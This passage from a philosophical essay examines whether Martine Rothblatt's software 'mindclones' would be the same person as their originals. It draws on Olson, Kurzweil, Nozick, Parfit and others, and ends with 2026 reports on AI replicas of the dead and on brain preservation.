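Suppose the shared mindfile updates every minute. Software-Ana learns about the headache at one minute past noon, but at noon one of them had it and the other didn't. Updating every second would shorten the gap without closing it. Even if the gap closed and they had matching headaches at every instant, there would still be two of them, as with the two new dimes that are perfectly alike.

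Walker similarly imagines a thousand replicas waking at the same moment in identical rooms. Their experiences would not yet have diverged, but we could still ask whether any of them was you, so he treats divergence as the less serious objection. Synchronising helps with divergence but doesn't answer the argument from duplication.

A different kind of link between the brain and the software might do better. The two halves of Ana's brain process different things, and we count her as one person partly because each half has quick access to what the other is doing. If the brain and the software were linked that closely, there might be one mind that saw the kitchen and the page together and felt the headache while reading. It would be reasonable to call that mind one person. Rothblatt comes close to this idea in her 2012 article, where she compares a mind running in several instantiations to a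 mind using several sets of neurons in one skull.

But a mindfile is a record, so learning from it what software-Ana did this morning is more like reading a very good diary than having been there. *What Are Mindclones?* doesn't explain how the link would put a memory into a living brain. Without a way to do that, brain-Ana would have to read or watch the updates. If software-Ana had sixteen waking hours a day and brain-Ana could review them at ten times normal speed, catching up would take more than an hour and a half every day, and she might well stop doing it.

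In her 2009 account, Rothblatt says a mindclone and its original remain one person even if they never update each other. On that account, synchronising can't be what makes them one person, though it makes the claim easier to believe. The 2014 book seems to make synchronising more important. According to The Escapist, updates and continuing interaction would "maintain the twin minds as one", which suggests that without them there might be two. The reviewer asks how much a mindclone could grow before it became a new person.

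### When a mindclone wants a divorce

Rothblatt has given different answers over time to the question of whether a mindclone is the same person as its original. In 2009 she wrote of an original and a mindclone who had gone their separate ways, "They are the same person." She held that even life-changing later experiences could not alter that.

In March 2010 Rothblatt worked out what this would mean in law. Before a mindclone could share Ana's legal identity, Ana would have to swear, after at least a year, that they were one, and accept that any reward or penalty the mindclone received would also apply to her. If a certified mindclone later diverged from her, Rothblatt would consider this something like mental illness. Specialists could repair the mindclone, or in the worst cases Ana could end it painlessly. Rothblatt would not consider this murder, because the mindclone was part of Ana's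 own identity.

She adds that each may do with the other what people may do with themselves, "and vice versa". Taken literally, this would let software-Ana decide that brain-Ana had drifted and have her painlessly killed. Few people would accept that, and I doubt Rothblatt meant it. According to The Escapist, she says in the 2014 book that deleting a mindclone should bring the same penalties as abusing a mind in a living brain, though she may have been thinking of deletion by other people.

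By 2012 Rothblatt treated drifting apart as a reason for separation. A version of a person who wanted its own legal identity could go to court with psychologists' evidence that it had changed enough "as to constitute a new person". The court might then issue a birth certificate, or what she calls a beingness certificate. One version could also bring the case against another, and nobody would have to prove fault, as in a no-fault divorce. She expected the vast majority to stay together. In the 2014 interview with Hiscott, she estimated that as many as half might part if mindclones and originals got on about as well as married couples do.

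The consent form for LifeNaut, the Terasem project that collects mindfiles, also refers to new "legally independent persons". This is weak evidence of what Rothblatt believes about identity, since a consent form has to protect the organisation whichever view of identity is correct. But the wording doesn't seem to promise that the participant and the software will be one person.

Perhaps the consent form and the 2009 essay can be reconciled, because the law can treat one human being as having more than one legal role. A woman who is trustee for her niece holds the trust's money separately from her own, and nobody thinks she is two people. A court could likewise give brain-Ana and software-Ana separate bank accounts and votes while leaving it to philosophers to say whether they were one person. Separate votes would also be practical. The Escapist reports that in the book a mindclone and its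 original cast the same vote, and it is unclear what should happen if they disagree on election day.

It doesn't rescue the 2012 proposal, which allows legal separation only if psychologists certify that the version is a new person. Rothblatt could change the test so that the psychologists only had to say that the two would be better off apart, or she could give up the 2009 claim and accept that a mindclone can gradually become someone else.

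The second course is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mindclone is the same person as its original. Suppose software-Ana is Ana on Tuesday, and a court grants her separation on Thursday. If Thursday's mindclone is the same person as Tuesday's, she is still Ana, and the court has made a mistake. If the court is right, either the mindclone was never Ana, or Ana stopped existing in the computer between Tuesday and Thursday and somebody new began, without either of them noticing. Divorce is a poor comparison because a husband and wife are two people throughout the marriage.

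The 2012 article also hints at how she might reply, since it says that even within one brain we keep up "the fiction of a singular, constant identity". If identity is a useful fiction, a court can extend it to a mindclone and later withdraw it without any hidden fact having to change. But then saying that Ana and her mindclone are the same person reports a decision about how to treat them, and other people could decide differently.

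Any such decision would have to deal with crime. Walker imagines two inventors of a copying machine, McCoy and Hatfield, who want to kill each other. If the law ties identity to the body, McCoy can kill Hatfield and step into the machine, which destroys his body and makes a replica. The replica came into being after the murder, so the law can't punish it. Walker takes this as a reason for the law to base identity on psychological continuity instead. He applies the distinction between types and tokens to legal and moral responsibility at more length in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*.

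No-fault separation could bring the loophole back. Software-Ana might commit a fraud on Tuesday and become a new legal person on Thursday, leaving brain-Ana, who had sworn to share her penalties, to answer for it. A court could close the loophole by making the new person liable for whatever the mindclone did before the separation. But the court would then contradict itself, because it would be punishing software-Ana for committing the fraud on Tuesday after certifying that she did not yet exist that day.

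## Whether a mindclone would save its original from death

If Ana's body dies while her mindclone is still running, and Rothblatt is right, Ana survives because she was also living in the software. In the October 2009 essay that IEET published, Rothblatt imagines a mindclone in this position insisting that she is still alive. Rothblatt thinks calling her dead would be as wrong as calling a person dead for becoming paraplegic.

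### What Rothblatt promises

Rothblatt defines techno-immortality as living so long that death, other than by suicide, is no longer a factor in one's life. This is not eternal life, and she says she doesn't mean living until the sun explodes. She expects mindclones to last because information can outlive whatever holds it. People still read texts first cut into stone thousands of years ago, and a mindclone, unlike a text, would want to go on existing.

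Keeping copies on several servers would help. Suppose there are three, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year, and that engineers replace a lost copy before the next year begins. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. They probably wouldn't be independent, since one unpaid bill could close all three accounts.

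At first Ana would be stuck in cyberspace, where she could read books, watch films and see her friends online. Rothblatt expects her to get a body back later, within decades if progress is fast or a few centuries if it is slow. It might be a robot, or a human body grown outside a womb, which Rothblatt calls a "sleeve", a term she takes from the novelist Richard Morgan. Engineers would either grow the sleeve's brain to match the mindclone's patterns, or let it grow naturally and put a small computer in the skull to control it. The essay doesn't discuss what would happen to any mind the naturally grown brain already had.

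None of this helps to show that the mindclone is Ana. If it is somebody else, the sleeve gives somebody else a body.

### Tearing up the death certificate

In her 2012 article on revived persons, Rothblatt defines death as the irreversible end of all brain function. Suppose Ana had been declared dead, leaving only a mindfile, and mindware later woke her in an android body. Rothblatt argues that Ana's consciousness, the most important of her brain's functions, would not have ended irreversibly, because it would have come back. She concludes that we should then tear up the death certificate and agree that Ana never died. She points out that someone with a mechanical heart is still alive, and asks why the same shouldn't be true of someone with a mechanical brain.

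She is right that a brain can stop without its owner being dead. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient later wakes up. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, opens with a patient whose aneurysm is too deep for ordinary surgery, and argues that brain preservation followed by uploading would cure death. But the cooled patient wakes because the same brain starts again, whereas Ana's brain stays stopped and a computer begins to do something similar. The comparison with surgery doesn't settle whether that counts as Ana's consciousness coming back, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

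The comparison with a mechanical heart doesn't settle whether a mindclone would save its original either. A mechanical heart keeps a patient alive by pumping that patient's blood. If engineers built a device that copied the exact rhythm of Ana's heart and put it in another person's chest, Ana would be no better off.

Rothblatt also suggests that a court could give the revived person a new birth certificate. Either document might secure that person's rights, which is mostly what a lawyer needs. But the two are very different for Ana, because a new birth certificate would treat the woman in the android body as a new person.

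In her interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Rothblatt points out that fifty years earlier nobody would have understood a "do not resuscitate" order, because a stopped heart meant death. She expected such orders to cover mindclones before the end of the 2020s. People may well get used to that idea, as they did to resuscitation, but a defibrillator revives the same body whose heart stopped.

### Would she agree to be killed?

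People at Rothblatt's talks sometimes tell her that she surely wouldn't agree to be killed in favour of her mindclone. In *What Are Mindclones?* she replies that she likes her body quite a bit, but that if the mindclone could have one as good or better, she "would not be any worse off, save for the trauma of the killing".

Rothblatt estimates that nobody will be able to offer such a body for decades, so she can refuse today without contradicting herself. A refusal would be weak evidence about identity anyway, because an animal that fears death will fear it whether or not a mindclone is the same person as its original.

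Suppose that at noon on Friday brain-Ana is dying in a hospital bed, while software-Ana has a new body and plans to spend Saturday at the beach. What does brain-Ana have to look forward to?

Ana has already had a mindclone for four days. When software-Ana read a letter on Wednesday, brain-Ana was in her kitchen and experienced nothing of it. Rothblatt says the mindclone will be Ana on Saturday in the same sense as it was on Wednesday. In that case the day at the beach will be Ana's in the same way that reading the letter was, and brain-Ana will experience none of it. Unlike with the letter, she also won't be able to ask about it afterwards.

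Rothblatt could answer that nobody feels Saturday's sun on Friday. Ana will feel it on Saturday, though no longer through her brain. This is consistent, but when we look forward to tomorrow, we expect the experience we are having now to continue into tomorrow's. Software-Ana's experience on Friday will continue into Saturday at the beach, while the experience in the hospital bed will end. Even if there is only one Ana, the prospect of Saturday seems to comfort only the part of her that isn't dying.

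The exception for trauma is also awkward. If the last update to the mindfile came before the killing, software-Ana would remember no trauma. The killing could still be terrible for brain-Ana, who would then have something to lose that software-Ana would not.

### Sending a person by telegraph

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies come from a simpler problem, which is that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, as a body does, but it can't replace them all at once and still exist. To move it, you have to move some of its matter. Nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph, and if Ana is an animal or a brain, nobody can send her either. Olson says that if uploading worked, you could send a person written down in a letter, which is close to a literal description of a mindfile.

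He also imagines two societies that own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring him back to attract visitors. The British want only a replica to question, because they fear that questioning Wittgenstein himself would traumatize him and think he has suffered enough for philosophy. If uploading moves people, the two societies must do the same thing, so there is no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and making a replica. Rothblatt could accept this and say that the British can't have what they want, but then a museum couldn't build a talking replica of Ana without putting Ana herself in the museum.

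Olson argues that Rothblatt can't defend her view by saying that Ana is a pattern and not a material thing, because patterns don't change, whereas Ana falls asleep and wakes up. He thinks the best defence may be the view that lasting things consist of temporal parts, much as a film consists of frames, and that any collection of such parts makes up a thing. One material thing would then consist of Ana's body until Friday and the mindclone's computer afterwards, without anyone having to transfer it to the computer.

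But such things are plentiful. Another consists of Ana's body until Friday and the hospital's coffee machine afterwards. Rothblatt would have to explain why Ana is the thing that ends up in the computer and not the thing that stops on Friday, presumably by appealing to psychological continuity. So Olson hasn't quite ruled out that Ana could survive as her mindclone, but defending that possibility takes some controversial metaphysics and still leaves open whether she would.

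In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, Hauskeller (2012) says it is conceivable, though perhaps unlikely, that a machine that reproduced all the functional relations in a brain would have different experiences from that brain, or none. He compares this to two artworks that look exactly alike but are about different things. This is a bigger worry for a mindclone than for the brain copies he discusses, because mindware would have no brain to copy.

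Even if the experiences matched, Hauskeller thinks they could belong to a different self. Defenders of uploading compare a mind to a novel, which survives in every copy, but he says they forget the reader. Two people reading the same sentence of *Ulysses* have the same thing in mind, but they are still two people. This is a good answer to the comparison with books, but it doesn't tell us what a self is. Hauskeller says that only information can be copied and that a self isn't information, which Rothblatt would deny.

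He adds that we love people for things like the way they hold a knife or sip their tea, so an upload would at best continue "a stripped-down, rudimentary self". Rothblatt's sleeves would answer part of this objection if they were ever developed.

### Kurzweil's second you

Kurzweil introduced Rothblatt's book, but he doubts that a copy of you would be you. In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from one of his own books, he describes a thought experiment in terms close to hers. While you sleep, somebody scans your brain and puts the "mind file" into a new body. In the morning you meet your "mind clone", You 2, who is delighted with the body, and your friends are happy too. Then somebody suggests disposing of the old you. Kurzweil expects you to object, and concludes that You 2 is conscious but a different person.

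Ray Kurzweil prefers gradual replacement, in which surgeons swap one small part of your brain after another for a device until nothing biological remains. He thinks you survive this because there are never two of you. He admits that the result is entirely equivalent to "You 2", his name for a copy made by scanning your brain while you still exist.

The equivalence has long bothered Kurzweil. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) repeats an argument about copying from Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002). If someone copied him and destroyed the original, that would be "the end of me". Gradual replacement has the same result, so it must be the end of him too. But the body replaces its own molecules all the time, and he asks whether somebody else is constantly taking his place. That essay leaves the puzzle open. In the 2012 extract, he treats the body's natural turnover as a reason to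 trust gradual replacement.

Bauer writes in *The Problem of Smith* that Kurzweil took much the same position in a 2024 book. Bauer objects that both methods preserve the pattern, so if only one of them preserves you, you can't be just a pattern. That seems right. Bauer concludes that what is missing is a soul, but a continuing process in the brain would fit the case equally well.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the two methods stand or fall together. They connect them through an imaginary operation that replaces every neuron at the same instant:

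- Copying differs from instant replacement only in distance. Even a device beside a neuron is tens of microns away from it, and over a whole brain these small moves add up to hundreds of kilometres. It would be strange if a few more metres across a room made the difference between life and death.
- Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Finishing in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and finishing in one day means about a million. No particular speed looks like the point at which the patient starts to die.

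Hauskeller replies to arguments from small steps that water at 20 degrees stays liquid if you cool it by one degree, and then by another, but eventually freezes. This reply works better against Kurzweil than against Wiley and Koene. They assume that every version of the operation produces the same brain, down to the last atom, whereas cooling water far enough produces something different, ice.

But that assumption also means Wiley and Koene's argument doesn't apply to a mindfile. A mindclone has no copy of Ana's brain, so gradually replacing her brain wouldn't have produced the same thing. They also exclude flawed copies and cases in which the original is still around, as Ana is until Friday. Their conclusion is also conditional, because if gradual replacement kills the patient, as Kurzweil feared in his essay, copying does too.

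In the 2010 paper from which he took his chapter on uploading, Chalmers discusses reconstructing a person from records, which is closer to Rothblatt's plan. He treats this as similar to copying a brain. Someone who thinks a copy preserves the person has reason to think an accurate reconstruction would too, and someone who thinks a copy is a new person should think the same of a reconstruction. An accurate reconstruction of Ana would be difficult because many slightly different minds could have written the same diaries.

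### The best candidate left

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed a view on which Ana's death might make the mindclone Ana. A later person is Ana if she is Ana's "closest continuer", meaning that her character and memories come from Ana's and are close enough to them, and that nobody else at the time has as good a claim. On Wednesday brain-Ana has the better claim, so the mindclone is someone else. By Saturday brain-Ana is gone and the mindclone is the best candidate left, so it is Ana if it is close enough to her.

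This gives Ana some hope without putting her in two places at once. It also avoids a problem Olson finds in a simpler rule, on which you survive only if exactly one later person is continuous with you. Under that rule, switching on the mindclone on Monday would have ended Ana's existence, even though she felt fine.

But on Nozick's view, whether the mindclone is Ana depends on what happens to another body, which is what Schneider objected to. If the doctors restarted Ana's heart five minutes after she died, the mindclone would presumably stop being Ana. Rothblatt's spare copies could also prevent Ana from surviving. If three equally good mindclones were running on three servers, none would be the closest, and Ana would be dead until only one was still running.

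Rothblatt couldn't adopt this view without changing her position, since she says the mindclone is Ana from the start.

### Surviving without being the same person

Derek Parfit gives Ana more reason for hope. Suppose surgeons put each half of her brain into a separate new body, and both patients wake up with her memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be Ana, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. Perhaps neither is Ana. But if only one half had survived the operation, many people would say that Ana had survived, and it is hard to believe that she would die just because the other half survived too.

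Parfit concluded that we should care about what he called Relation R rather than identity. Relation R consists of the links that make up psychological continuity, whatever causes them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he discussed a version of the astronaut case much like Ana's Friday, in which the machine leaves the original man on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit thought that the replica is someone else, but that the dying man should regard his prospect as about as good as ordinary survival.

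This view fits a mindfile better than Rothblatt's own account does. Relation R comes in degrees, so a mindclone with gaps could preserve some of what matters about Ana, and more if her diaries were frank. If the mindfile had not been updated since Monday, the intentions that brain-Ana formed in hospital would be lost. If it included Friday morning, software-Ana could carry them out.

So Ana could reasonably be glad about Saturday. She would have to give up Rothblatt's thesis, though, because on this view the woman at the beach may be a different person. She might also reach a less comforting conclusion, that if ordinary survival is no more than this, perhaps it never mattered as much as she thought.

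### Mindclones in late 2026

In October 2026 MIT Technology Review included mindclones among six ways of keeping a mind going. ChinaTechNews' repost of the article, *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), lists their status as "Available in unconscious formats". Rothblatt defines a mindclone as conscious, so the available versions are imitations.

People are already using these imitations. Simon-Lawrence (2026), in *His Girlfriend Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied*, reports on services that make digital replicas of the dead. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds humans will talk to AI ghosts of the dead*, describes a University of Colorado Boulder study in which all the participants preferred a simulation that spoke as the dead person, in the first person, and said they would use one again.

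That preference is poor evidence that anyone has survived, since a replica can comfort the living whether or not it is the person they miss. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who gave her 15-year-old son a clone with her personality and values that he could ask for advice. The clone may have been useful to him even though his mother was still away.

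Others are trying to preserve the brain itself. Prisco (2026), in *Huge leap for brain preservation*, reproduces a news report that researchers have preserved an entire mammalian brain with a technique that the company Nectome will offer to terminally ill people. Nectome would store the brain and body essentially indefinitely, hoping that someone can one day read out the information. Olson's objection would apply to that readout as much as to a mindfile.
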